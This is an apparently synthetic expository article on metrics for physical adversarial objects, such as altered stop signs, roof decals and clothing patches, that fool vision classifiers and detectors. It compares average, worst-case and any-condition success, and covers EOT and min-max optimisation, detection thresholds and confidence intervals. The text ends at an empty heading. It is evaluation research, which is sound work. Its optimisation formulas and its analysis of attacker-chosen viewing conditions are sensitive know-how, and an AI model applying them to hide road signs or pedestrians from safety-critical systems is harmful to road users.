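# Measuring the success of adversarial objects across viewing conditions: average, worst-case and quantile metrics, and what they predict in the physical world

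## Adversarial objects, viewing conditions and the table of successes

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. For a vision model, the input is a picture, and the change can be so slight that a person doesn't notice it, or notices it but still sees what the picture shows. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), dates the first effective methods for producing such inputs against neural networks to 2013. Under its fairly strict definition, the attacker can make the model give whichever wrong answer the attacker chooses. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) calls this a targeted attack and distinguishes it from an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer.

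An adversarial object is a physical image, patch, printed item or texture altered so that a vision model misreads it. In *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022) divide the process into four steps: designing the pattern digitally, manufacturing it, capturing it with a camera, and feeding the image to the model. An attacker could also tamper with the camera or shine light on the scene, but using an adversarial object involves neither, so whoever places the object cannot control the camera.

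### What printing and photographing do to an attack

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, ran the first print-and-photograph test. They altered photographs to fool Inception v3, an image classifier, printed them on an office printer and photographed the printouts with a phone. The conditions were gentle, with ordinary indoor light and the camera pointing roughly straight at the page. One of their methods alters an image in many small steps towards the label that the classifier considers least likely. At the largest alteration they printed, it fooled the classifier on 99% of the images as files and 40% as photographs. The 40% overstates the attack's effect, because the classifier also misread 29% of the photographs of unaltered images. A much cruder, single-step method fooled the classifier on about 64% of the images both before and after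 printing. Kurakin and colleagues suspect that the many-step methods depend on finer patterns, which are lost when the image is printed and photographed.

To see which part of the process made the attacks fail, they also applied one change at a time, digitally, to 1,000 images and computed a *destruction rate*. This is the share of images, among those the model reads correctly when clean and wrongly when adversarially altered, that it reads correctly again after the change. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed under 5% of the attacks for two of the methods and under 20% for the least-likely-label method. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more of the attacks made with many-step methods, at rates that could reach 80 to 90%.

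An adversarial sign on a road faces more obstacles than a sheet of paper on a desk. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) list them in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. Distance, angle, light and weather vary, the attacker cannot alter the background, a camera may not register a very faint change, and a printer cannot reproduce every colour. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, quantify the loss of detail for decals on vehicle roofs seen from the air. Their pattern is 256 dots wide on a decal two metres across, and one camera pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground. The whole decal therefore reaches the model roughly 36 pixels across, and each pixel blends a block about seven dots wide, which removes any attack that depends on finer texture.

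Distance has a similar effect. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, printed stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which for signs that small stands in for a real sign several metres away. At the shorter distance YOLO, an object detector, found 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered by one many-step method. At the longer distance it found 28% and 27%, so the attack had almost no effect there, and the detector was just bad at finding small signs. Anyone who had photographed only the altered signs would have concluded that distance made no difference, because the detector missed about seven in ten of them at both distances.

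More distance can also help the attacker. In the same experiment, a coarser pattern that the group had designed to fool a traffic-sign classifier reduced detection more from further away. The detector found altered signs 70% as often as clean ones at 0.5 metres, but only 23% as often at 1.5 metres.

Viewing angle matters too. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, stuck printed patches on seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and photographed each from roughly 300 positions. From under a metre, the patches worked in 62.6% of the near-head-on pictures, 30.2% of those taken at 15 to 45 degrees, and 0.2% of those taken beyond 45 degrees. From one to three metres, they worked in 66.9% of the pictures taken beyond 45 degrees. This difference suggests that the effect of angle depends on distance, but it is weak evidence because the groups of pictures may contain different mixes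 of objects.

Such losses can change which attack works best. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) found that strips laid around a car did best in digital tests, but a patch on the roof did best when the attacks were printed and filmed from above.

### Transformations, families and distributions

A *condition* is one combination of angle, distance, light, camera and other factors that affect how the object appears in an image. Simulations represent a condition with a *transformation*, a function $t$ that takes the attacker's image $x'$ and returns the image $t(x')$ that the model receives. Simple transformations rotate, shrink or brighten the image, or add noise to it. For a solid object, $t$ wraps a flat texture around a three-dimensional shape and renders the result from some camera position.

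Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, wrote that a pattern able to fool a detector would have to withstand "a wide family of parametric distortions", including scale, view angle and illumination. A **transformation family** is the set of conditions that someone considers possible, and a **transformation distribution** also gives each condition a probability.

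In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) used both a family of viewing conditions and a distribution over it. For flat images, they allowed rescaling by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, rotation of up to 22.5 degrees either way, slight lightening or darkening, noise, and any shift that kept the image in frame. These ranges define the family, and drawing each value uniformly at random from its range defines the distribution. For a camera that mostly captures signs straight on, the family would be the same but the probabilities would be quite different.

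Outside a simulation, nobody often knows how likely each viewing condition is. Athalye and colleagues photographed their physical objects, including a 3D-printed turtle, while walking around them and moving the camera up and down. They declined to call the viewpoints "random" because they had not sampled them from a concrete distribution.

The distribution enters the attack itself through **expectation over transformation**, or EOT, which the same paper introduced and which Shrestha and colleagues still used in 2026. Rather than fooling the model on one picture, the attacker looks for the altered image that does best on average:

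$$\underset{x'}{\arg\max}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y^{*} \mid t(x')\big) \;-\; \lambda\, d\big(t(x'),\, t(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $T$ is the distribution of transformations, and $y^{*}$ is the wrong label that the attacker wants. $P(y^{*} \mid t(x'))$ is the probability that the model assigns that label to the transformed image. The second term penalizes visible change. In it, $d$ measures how different the altered and original images look after the same transformation, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. $\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}$ is the average over transformations drawn from $T$, so common conditions count more than rare ones. Conditions outside $T$ have no weight, and Athalye and colleagues state that the method guarantees nothing for them.

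EOT averages log-probabilities, not successes. Suppose there are five equally likely conditions, ignoring visibility. One object gives the wrong label a probability of 0.9 in four conditions and 0.01 in the fifth, while another gives it 0.4 in all five. The average log-probabilities are about −1.01 and −0.92, so the second object scores higher under EOT. But if the true label has a probability of 0.5 in every condition for the second object, that object never fools the model, whereas the first does so in four conditions out of five. The logarithm lets a single near-zero probability lower the average sharply. Even so, EOT is far from requiring success in every condition, which min-max attacks aim for by optimising the worst case.

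### The success table

To measure success rather than optimise for it, one can start from a **success table**, with one row per object, one column per condition, and a mark wherever the attack worked. Suppose a tester has four adversarial objects and tries each in five conditions:

| Object | Head-on | Angled | Distant | Dusk | Glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – |
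| C | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – |
| D | – | – | – | – | ✓ |

A works everywhere and B fails only in glare. C needs a close, well-lit view, and D works in glare and nowhere else. With all conditions equally likely, the tester could report any of the following as "the success rate":

| Summary | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | marked cells, 12 of 20 | 60% |
| All-condition success | objects that work in every condition (A) | 25% |
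| Any-condition success | objects that work in at least one condition (all four) | 100% |
| Success in at least 80% of conditions | objects with four or five marks (A and B) | 50% |
| Best condition-wise success | the fullest column, head-on or angled, 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Worst condition-wise success | the emptiest column: distant, dusk or glare, 2 of 4 | 50% |

The two values of 50% agree by coincidence. One counts A and B, and the other counts A and D if we use the glare column.

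Part of the ordering holds in every success table. Average success is a weighted mean of the columns, so it lies between the worst column and the best. All-condition success cannot exceed the worst column, because an object that succeeds under every condition also succeeds in that column. Any-condition success cannot fall below the best column. The values here are therefore ordered as 25 (all-condition) ≤ 50 (worst column) ≤ 60 (average) ≤ 75 (best column) ≤ 100 (any-condition).

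Average success also depends on the distribution of viewing conditions. If head-on views make up 60% of what the camera sees and the other four conditions 10% each, average success rises to 67.5%. All-condition and any-condition success don't change, because they depend only on which conditions are in the family. Adding a sixth column for a condition in which no object succeeds, such as fog, would lower all-condition success from 25% to zero.

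Eykholt and colleagues published a real table of this kind. They photographed three altered stop signs at fifteen combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet and from head-on to 60 degrees, aiming to have a classifier label them "Speed Limit 45". Two signs succeeded in all fifteen settings and the third in ten. Average success was therefore 89% and all-condition success 67%, although with only three signs, a different result for one would change the all-condition figure by 33 points.

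Before anyone can summarise a table, they have to decide what counts as a success. Eykholt and colleagues also altered a right-turn sign so that the classifier would read it as a stop sign. It did so in eleven of fifteen photographs and gave another wrong answer in the other four. The success rate is therefore 73% if only the chosen label counts and 100% if any error does. They also counted a success only where the classifier read the clean sign correctly from the same distance and angle. This avoids crediting the attack with errors the classifier would make anyway, which is a risk with the A4 stop signs. For attacks that only need the model to fail, Yuan and Zhang address this by subtracting the failure rate without the patch from the failure rate with it.

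A cell can also hold a rate instead of a mark. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports success over 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. Experimenters also choose which distances and angles to test. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) argues that physical testing is often unsystematic and describes a laboratory protocol with distances from 2 to 9 metres and angles up to 45 degrees to either side and 20 degrees up or down.

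### Who chooses the column

Which summary is best depends on who or what picks the viewing condition. Often it is chance, as when a car approaches a sign and its camera sees the sign at distances and angles set by the road, in whatever light there is. Average success is then the natural metric, provided that each condition is weighted by how often cameras on that road encounter it.

An attacker may instead be able to choose the viewing condition, by waiting for dusk or picking a spot that catches the glare. If the attacker must use one condition for all four objects, the success rate is that of the best column, 75%. If the attacker can choose a condition for each object, showing D only in glare, the rate is any-condition success, 100%.

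Defenders can also choose viewing conditions, since they mount cameras and install lamps. A defender who fixes one condition in advance can limit the attack's success rate to 50%, the lowest of any column. If the defender can inspect each object in all five conditions and needs only one correct reading to catch it, only A escapes, and the success rate is 25%.

In most real cases, the attacker probably controls some conditions but not others. Yuan and Zhang, for example, assume an attacker who decides where the patch goes but does not fully control distance, angle or camera position. Traffic and weather may determine the conditions the attacker does not choose, and then neither the average nor the any-condition figure fits without adjustment.

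An attacker who doesn't know the table also gains little from being able to choose. Kurakin and colleagues tested this for the choice of rows. In one version of their experiment, they printed only images that had already fooled the classifier with high confidence as digital files. For the least-likely-label method at the largest alteration, printing and photographing destroyed 87.5% of these attacks, compared with 72.2% when they picked the images at random. The other many-step method showed the same pattern, but the single-step method did benefit from the selection.

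## Average success over conditions

For a single object, average success is the probability that the attack works in a condition drawn at random from the transformation distribution. Athalye and colleagues call this probability *adversariality* and define it for targeted attacks. Let $C(x, y)$ equal 1 if the classifier gives image $x$ the label $y$, and 0 otherwise. The adversariality of an altered image $x'$ with target label $y^{*}$ is

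$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\,C(t(x'),\, y^{*})\,\big]$$

where $T$ is the distribution of transformations, as in the EOT formula. The mean adversariality of a set of objects is the average success of the whole table, with each column weighted by its probability.

Angle, scale and brightness vary continuously, so a tester cannot try every condition and must estimate the expectation by sampling. The tester draws $n$ transformations independently from $T$, runs the classifier under each one and takes the share of hits. If the true probability is $p$, the standard error of this estimate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For an object that works 83% of the time, the standard error is 3.8 percentage points with 100 draws and 1.2 points with 1,000.

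### The 2018 experiments

Athalye and colleagues attacked Inception v3, the classifier that Kurakin and colleagues had used. For each of the first 1,000 validation images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, they picked a random target label, made one altered version and tested it under 1,000 random transformations. They then made textures for ten 3D models, including a barrel, a dog and a taxi, using 20 random target labels per model, and rendered each of the resulting 200 objects in 100 random poses. Finally, they 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, and took 100 photographs of each.

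| Objects | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label | Errors on unaltered version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images | 96.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% | 30.0% |
| 200 rendered objects | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% | 31.2% |
| Printed turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% | 0% |
| Printed baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% | 0% |

The first two rows are means, around which adversariality had a standard deviation of 4.4 points across the flat images and 21.7 points across the rendered objects. Sampling error accounts for little of the 21.7, since 100 poses per object contribute only about 3 points. No object can score above 100%, which is just 16.6 points over the mean. A standard deviation this large therefore requires some objects to score far below the mean, and the distribution does have a long left tail.

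Such a mean may not be typical of any single object. Suppose that four-fifths of the objects worked in 94% of poses and the rest in 40%. The mean would be 83.2% and the standard deviation 21.6 points, almost exactly the reported figures. Yet no object would work in close to 83% of poses, and one in five would fail more often than it succeeded. A coverage curve would directly show this split, which readers can only guess at from the mean and standard deviation.

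The classifier's accuracy on the unaltered images varied even more. Under the same transformations, it averaged 70.0%, with a standard deviation of 36.4 points. The classifier evidently recognised many of these images in nearly every condition and others in very few, which matters when deciding which errors to attribute to the attack.

### What counts as success against a classifier

If any wrong label counts, as it would for an attacker who only wants to stop the model from recognising the object, the flat images score 99.1% and the rendered objects 98.9%. The 13-point gap between them almost disappears because the rendered objects that missed the target label were mostly still misclassified. The turtle rises from 82% to 98% and the baseball from 59% to 90%. Many of the misses were close to the target. After "rifle", the turtle's most common labels were "revolver", "holster" and "assault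 rifle", and the classifier often mistook the baseball for coffee.

The untargeted rate needs to be compared with the classifier's ordinary error rate. The classifier misclassified 30% of the transformed images even without any adversarial change, but it gave them the randomly chosen target label only 0.01% of the time. The targeted rate of 96.4% therefore needs almost no correction, while the untargeted rate of 99.1% includes many errors that would have happened anyway. The two printed objects don't have this problem because the classifier labeled the unaltered prints correctly in every photograph.

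One remedy, which Eykholt and colleagues used for their road signs, is to drop the views that the model already misreads. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, do this in simulations of radar reflectors placed on and around vehicles to fool a model that classifies radar images. Their *fooling rate* is

$$\frac{\text{images read correctly without the attack and wrongly with it}}{\text{images read correctly without the attack}}$$

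They compute it for each class of vehicle over many viewing directions and then average the classes, so each class has equal weight however many images it has. Four optimised reflectors reached 69.1%, compared with 7.4% for randomly configured ones. The model was 99.6% accurate to begin with, so the filter removed almost no images. The same filter would remove 30% of the views of Athalye and colleagues' flat images.

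A filter that removes so much also changes the distribution of conditions. Suppose a camera sees signs equally often from near and far. The model reads every clean sign nearby but only one in five at a distance, and the attack works on 90% of the readable near views and 10% of the readable far ones. The average success rate is 50% if the two distances get equal weight, but 77% if all the views that pass the filter are pooled, because five-sixths of them are near. If the model can't read the clean object in any view under some condition, the success rate for that condition has a denominator of zero. Shrestha and colleagues report such a rate as undefined rather than zero, which would wrongly suggest that the model had resisted the attack.

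Even a model that recognises the clean object perfectly may fail just because something covers part of it. In simulations reported in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), detection failed for 4.65% of people in ordinary clothing, 38.19% of those wearing a randomly placed pattern, and 86.38% of those wearing an optimised one. Much of the 86.38% therefore comes from wearing any pattern, optimised or not. In a more extreme case, Shrestha and colleagues found that the FCOS detector missed 5.3% of vehicles with their optimised roof decal and 4.9% with an ordinary decal of the same size.

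Subtracting the control rate, as Shrestha and colleagues do, leaves 48 points for the thermal clothing. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) object in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* that subtraction can understate an attack when the control itself causes many failures, because an attack cannot hide a person whom the model already misses. They put a plain grey patch of the same size on the person, keep only the images in which the model still finds them, and report the share of those in which the adversarial patch makes the model miss the person. If the optimised clothing also hid everyone whom the random pattern hid, its success rate by this method would be 78%. Both calculations are legitimate, but a reader given the two figures without the methods would think they described different attacks.

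### Thresholds for detectors

A detector returns boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, so the tester has to decide when a box counts as finding the object. The usual rule requires a minimum confidence and a minimum overlap with the object's true box. The standard measure of overlap is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. *AdvSerial* (2026), which tests attacks on pedestrian detectors in elevated cameras, counts a detection as failed if the label is wrong or the confidence or IoU is 0.5 or less. The thermal-clothing experiments also used an IoU of 0.5, but set the confidence threshold at 0.7.

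A higher confidence threshold makes an attack look more successful. If a patch lowers the detector's confidence from 0.9 to 0.6, it succeeds at a threshold of 0.7 and fails at 0.5. Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, report that lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.4 can cut the success of earlier infrared attacks from over 90% to below 20%. Operators lower the threshold to avoid missing people and raise it to avoid false alarms, so Yong and colleagues plot success against the threshold instead of picking one value.

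The overlap threshold can even reverse the ranking of two models. Liang and colleagues placed digital patches on people in 331 images and tested ordinary detectors and vision-language models, which take a written request and can return a box. Among images that passed the grey-patch filter, the patch defeated Qwen3-VL-2B on 20.1% and PaliGemma 2-3B on 55.2% when the required IoU was 0.5, and on 95.6% and 68.6% when it was 0.9. Under attack, Qwen always returned a box, but often a slightly misplaced one, so many of its answers failed at the stricter threshold. PaliGemma mostly returned no box, which is a failure at any threshold.

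### The case against mean average precision

Many patch papers report how far the attack lowers *mean average precision* (mAP), the standard score for detectors, instead of a success rate. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that some box matches. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over object classes.

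Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, argue that mAP overstates the success of patch attacks in two ways. A patch may split one good box into several partial ones. If two boxes inside the true box each cover 40% of it, each has an IoU of 0.4. At a threshold of 0.5, they count as two false alarms and no detection, even though the detector has marked most of the person. A patch may also shrink the box to, say, the person's upper body. Cao and colleagues point out that a car would still brake in both cases. A plain success rate based on the same IoU threshold doesn't penalise the extra boxes, but it still counts both cases as successful attacks.

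Their alternative, the *practical attack success rate* (PASR), requires that no predicted box touch the person at all. They scored many published patches in all three ways. Three of the results against Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, show how much the choice matters:

| Patch | mAP (lower favours the attack) | Success rate at IoU 0.5 | PASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 82.5 | 17.0% | 23.1% |
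| NAP | 65.0 | 34.4% | 43.1% |
| T-SEA | 53.4 | 32.4% | 26.0% |

By mAP, T-SEA is clearly the strongest of the three. By PASR it barely beats random noise, and NAP is far ahead.

PASR counts an image as a success if the detector completely misses at least one person in it. This makes PASR stricter about boxes than the ordinary success rate, but more lenient about crowds, because one missed person is enough. Random noise can therefore score higher on PASR than on the ordinary success rate.

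Liang and colleagues take nearly the opposite view and consider misplaced boxes potentially more dangerous than missing ones. A system that receives no box can detect the failure, but a misplaced box looks like a normal answer and may give a false idea of the person's distance. This argument is convincing when the system has queried an object known to be present. On an open road, a missing box could also mean that the street is empty. PASR seems more relevant for emergency braking, while a robot that must reach or steer around an object needs the box in the right place.

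*Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection* (2019) questioned average precision because it counts any fake faces detected on the patch itself as false positives. The score is still used, for instance in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026), and it's a reasonable measure of how much a patch degrades a detector overall. But it pools and ranks boxes from many images, so it can't be used to work out which object escaped detection in which condition, or to fill in a success table.

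### How much 100 photographs can tell

The printed turtle's 82% comes from 100 photographs. If they were independent draws from a fixed distribution, the *Wilson interval* would give a range for the underlying probability. With $\hat{p}$ the observed share, $n$ the number of photographs and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} \;\pm\; \frac{\frac{z}{2n}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{4n\hat{p}(1-\hat{p}) + z^2}$$

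For 82 out of 100, the range is 80.8% ± 7.5 points, or about 73% to 88%. For the baseball's 59, it is about 49% to 68%. The two ranges don't overlap, so the difference between the objects is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of photographs.

The more familiar Wald interval is the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It is unreliable near 0% and 100%, where many attack results lie. The classifier recognised the turtle in 2% of photographs, which gives a Wald interval of −0.7% to 4.7% and a Wilson interval of 0.6% to 7.0%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) found that nominal 95% Wald intervals consistently contained the true value less than 95% of the time, while the rate for Wilson intervals was usually within 2.5 percentage points of the intended one.

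The Wilson formula assumes independent observations with the same probability of success, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) explains. Athalye and colleagues chose viewpoints by walking around the object, so the interval of 73% to 88% is only approximate. Photographs from neighbouring positions are likely to give the same result, and successive video frames even more so. If the 100 photographs carried only as much information as 20 independent ones, the interval would widen to about 61% to 93%. But a photographer who circles the object evenly may cover the angles better than random draws would, in which case 73% to 88% would be too wide. Without a record of how the photographer chose the positions, we can't tell which effect is larger.

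The interval also applies only to further photographs of that one turtle, not to other printed objects. The standard deviation of 21.7 points among the rendered objects suggests that a third print could easily have fallen well outside both ranges. To generalise across objects, a tester has to resample objects rather than pictures. Shrestha and colleagues do this for their simulated vehicles because repeated views of one parked vehicle are not independent. Their test set contains 2,534 views but only three vehicles, so they warn that the resulting intervals can establish very little.

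### Whose distribution?

The main objection to average success is that it depends on the chosen distribution of viewing conditions. More photographs would narrow the interval but would not remove that dependence. Athalye and colleagues designed the textures of their rendered and printed objects for any rotation, but varied the simulated camera's distance only between 2.5 and 3.0 units. The 83.4% is therefore an average over all angles at almost a single distance. The same objects would probably have scored much lower if the average had included views from ten times as far away.

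Shrestha and colleagues simulated aerial views of vehicles with an adversarial decal on the roof, and tested a model that labels each pixel. When the camera looked almost straight down, the attack succeeded on 69.1% of usable views from 19 to 30 metres up, 18.2% from 30 to 40 metres, 6.7% from 40 to 50 metres and 3.6% from 50 to 63 metres. With the same decal and model, the average success rate would be 24% for a drone that spends equal time in each band, under 4% for one that stays above 50 metres, and 69% for one that stays below 30 metres.

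The distribution of viewing conditions can also determine which of two attacks looks stronger. In *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020) optimised digital patches for 100 target labels over different ranges of rotation, then tested them at every angle. Patches designed for a wider range had a lower peak success but a higher average. As an invented example, suppose a specialised patch works 90% of the time within 45 degrees of upright and 10% of the time at other angles, while a general patch works 60% of the time at any angle. If all rotations are equally likely, the specialised patch averages 30%, half the general patch's success rate. If 90% of views are within 45 degrees of upright, the specialised patch does better, averaging 82%. The two averages are equal when 62.5% of views are within that range.

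The average is still a good measure when the condition is random and its distribution is known. If cameras encounter an object 10,000 times and average success is 24%, the expected number of failures is 2,400. This is true even if the encounters are correlated, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Someone estimating the harm from ordinary, unplanned encounters needs this number, which can't be calculated from all-condition or any-condition success.

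The tester rarely knows the distribution of conditions that the user will face. Publishing success for each condition separately largely solves this, because users can then apply their own weights, although no weighting can make up for a condition that nobody tested. Users need the success rate for each combination of angle and altitude, not just separate lists for each. The four altitude rates above come only from near-vertical views, so they don't apply to a drone with a tilted camera. Shrestha and colleagues also plot success for each combination of angle and altitude, which the operator of such a drone would need.

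## Success in every condition

All-condition success is the share of objects that fool the model in every condition tested. Let $s_{jc}$ equal 1 if object $j$ works in condition $c$, and 0 otherwise. For $N$ objects and a transformation family $C$,

$$\text{all-condition success} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\;\min_{c \in C}\, s_{jc}$$

This metric takes the minimum over conditions for each object before averaging over objects, so an object counts as a success only if it succeeds in every condition. Reversing the order gives the success rate in the worst single condition, which can be much higher because different objects may fail in different conditions.

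Requiring success in every condition makes sense when the attacker controls none of the conditions and a single failure defeats or exposes the attack. Hiding a sign from commercial traffic-sign recognition comes close to this case. According to *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), these systems commonly remember a sign once they have detected it, so a pattern meant to hide a stop sign has to work for as long as the sign is in view. At normal driving speed that is at least two to five seconds, which the study divides into at least two to five segments. If a pattern had an independent 90% chance of working in each segment, it would work in all of five segments only 59% of the time. The measure is too strict when the attacker can choose the moment or the system ignores isolated detections.

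Researchers often call all-condition success the "worst case", meaning worst for the attacker. A security engineer would normally mean worst for the defender, which is any-condition success. In the invented table of four objects, all-condition success was 25%, but every object fooled the model in at least one condition. A reader who took "worst case" in the engineer's sense could mistake 25% for the most an attacker could achieve.

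### How an average can give up a hard condition

Suppose an attacker uses EOT with five equally likely conditions and ignores visibility. One image gives the target label a probability of 0.99 in four conditions and 0.2 in the fifth, where the correct label gets the other 0.8. A second image gives the target label 0.6 in all five. The average log-probabilities are −0.33 and −0.51, so EOT selects the first image, even though it fails in the fifth condition and the second succeeds in all five.

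Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, argue that this happens with adversarial camouflage for cars. They mapped the camera angles from which detectors still found the car under three EOT-based methods, and the failures fell in similar regions. They say the car's shape and uncamouflaged parts make some views hard for any pattern, and that easier views dominate early optimisation, so the pattern settles before it can adapt to the hard ones. The maps are good evidence that some views are hard, but weaker evidence that averaging causes the failures, because the same regions would stand out even if each method had done as well there as any pattern could.

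### The min-max attack

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization*, let the weights on the conditions change during the attack. Let $F_i(\delta)$ be the average loss under the $i$-th of $K$ kinds of transformation, where $\delta$ is the alteration to the image and a lower loss is better for the attacker. The problem is

$$\min_{\delta}\;\max_{w}\;\; \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i F_i(\delta)\;-\;\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(w_i-\frac{1}{K}\Big)^2$$

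The weights $w_i$ cannot be negative and must sum to 1, and $\delta$ must stay within a size limit.

Without the second term, the maximum would put all the weight on the condition with the highest loss, so the attacker would be minimising the worst loss. Wang and colleagues found that this makes the optimisation unstable, so they added a penalty for moving away from equal weights, with $\gamma$ setting its strength. When $\gamma$ is very large, every weight is $1/K$ and the problem reduces to EOT with equally likely transformations. Their algorithm alternates between changing the image slightly to lower the weighted loss and changing the weights slightly to favour the conditions where the loss is still high.

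For given losses, and as long as no weight reaches zero, the maximising weights are

$$w_i = \frac{1}{K} + \frac{F_i - \bar{F}}{\gamma}$$

where $\bar{F}$ is the mean loss over conditions. The experiment described below used $K = 6$ and $\gamma = 10$, so a condition with a loss 1 above the mean would get a weight of 26.7% instead of 16.7%. Putting these weights back into the objective gives $\bar{F} + \frac{K}{2\gamma}\mathrm{Var}(F)$, the average loss plus a penalty on its variance across conditions. With the penalty on, then, the method is a compromise between EOT and a pure worst-case search.

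Wang and colleagues tested it against four small classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Any wrong label counted as a success. Each altered image had six versions: unchanged, flipped horizontally, flipped vertically, brightened, gamma-corrected (another brightness adjustment), and cropped and enlarged. The averages come from an earlier version of the paper, *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness* (2019).

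| Model | Average, EOT | Average, min-max | All six versions, EOT | All six versions, min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85.05% | 85.65% | 55.88% | 60.03% |
| B | 91.06% | 91.78% | 72.21% | 77.43% |
| C | 87.26% | 88.63% | 56.51% | 63.58% |
| D | 87.65% | 88.97% | 61.13% | 67.49% |

In the table, all-condition success under EOT is 19 to 31 points below average success on the same images. Min-max raised average success by only 0.6 to 1.4 points, but it raised all-condition success by 4.2 to 7.1 points and took 1.31 times the computing time. Someone who saw only the averages would probably have thought the extra time was wasted. These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the networks are small, nothing was printed, and few cameras are used upside down.

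For model A, the gain came from the harder versions of the images. The classifier's accuracy fell from 21.93% to 18.05% on the horizontally flipped images and from 20.03% to 16.78% on the cropped ones, but rose by one to two points on the unchanged, brightened and gamma-corrected ones.

The gain can be much larger when the conditions differ more in difficulty. In another of the group's experiments, the conditions were four classifiers of handwritten digits, and each altered image had to fool all of them. With equal weights, two classifiers misclassified almost every image, but the other two still classified 41% and 35% correctly, and only 48% of images fooled all four. Min-max raised the accuracy of the two easily fooled classifiers by less than 1.5 points each, cut the accuracy of the other two to 7% and 6%, and increased the share of images that fooled all four to 90%. With the weights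 fixed in advance at their average values from the min-max attack, the share was 78%. Much of the benefit therefore came from knowing which classifiers were hard to fool, and the rest from adjusting the weights during each attack.

Min-max can also lower average success. In a third experiment, a single alteration had to work on ten different photographs. Against GoogLeNet, a larger classifier, min-max raised the share of sets in which the alteration worked on all ten from 0.4% to 2.4%, but lowered average success from 59% to 45%. Equal weights would have been the better choice unless the attacker needed all ten to succeed.

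### What the columns reveal about the rows

Many papers report the success rate in each condition but not how many objects succeeded in all of them. If the rates are $p_1, \dots, p_K$, all-condition success must satisfy

$$\max\Big(0,\; 1-\sum_{i=1}^{K}(1-p_i)\Big)\;\le\;\text{all-condition success}\;\le\;\min_i\, p_i$$

The share of objects that succeed in every condition reaches its upper limit if every object that fails in any condition also fails in the hardest one. The share falls to its lower limit, when that limit is above zero, if no object fails in more than one condition.

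Under EOT, model A still classified 10.80% of the unchanged images correctly, 21.93% of the horizontally flipped ones, 14.75% of the vertically flipped, 11.52% of the brightened, 10.66% of the gamma-corrected and 20.03% of the cropped. These are the attack's failure rates. They add up to 89.69%, and the largest is 21.93%, so success in all six conditions could have been anywhere from 10.3% to 78.1%. If failures in different versions were independent, success in all six would be the product of the six success rates, about 37.5%. It was actually 55.88%, so the failures cluster on the same images. When the attack failed on an image at least once, it failed on two of the six versions on average.

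Some of this clustering may come from the classifier's ordinary errors rather than from the attack. Success here is 100% minus accuracy, so it appears to include images that the classifier got wrong before they were altered. Model A classifies only 55.36% of clean images correctly. If the other 44.64% counted as successes in all six versions, and failures among the rest were independent across versions, all-condition success would be 52.7%. Errors on clean images could therefore explain nearly all the clustering for model A.

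They can't for model B, which classifies 84.18% of clean images correctly. The prediction under independence is 56.7%, and the same correction raises it to 58.4%, but the actual figure was 72.21%. Another likely cause is that the unchanged, brightened and gamma-corrected versions look much alike, so an attack that fails on one will probably fail on the others. Treating those three as a single condition raises the prediction for model B to 64.5%. The remaining gap of nearly eight points suggests that some images are hard to attack in any version.

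### Recent attacks still report averages

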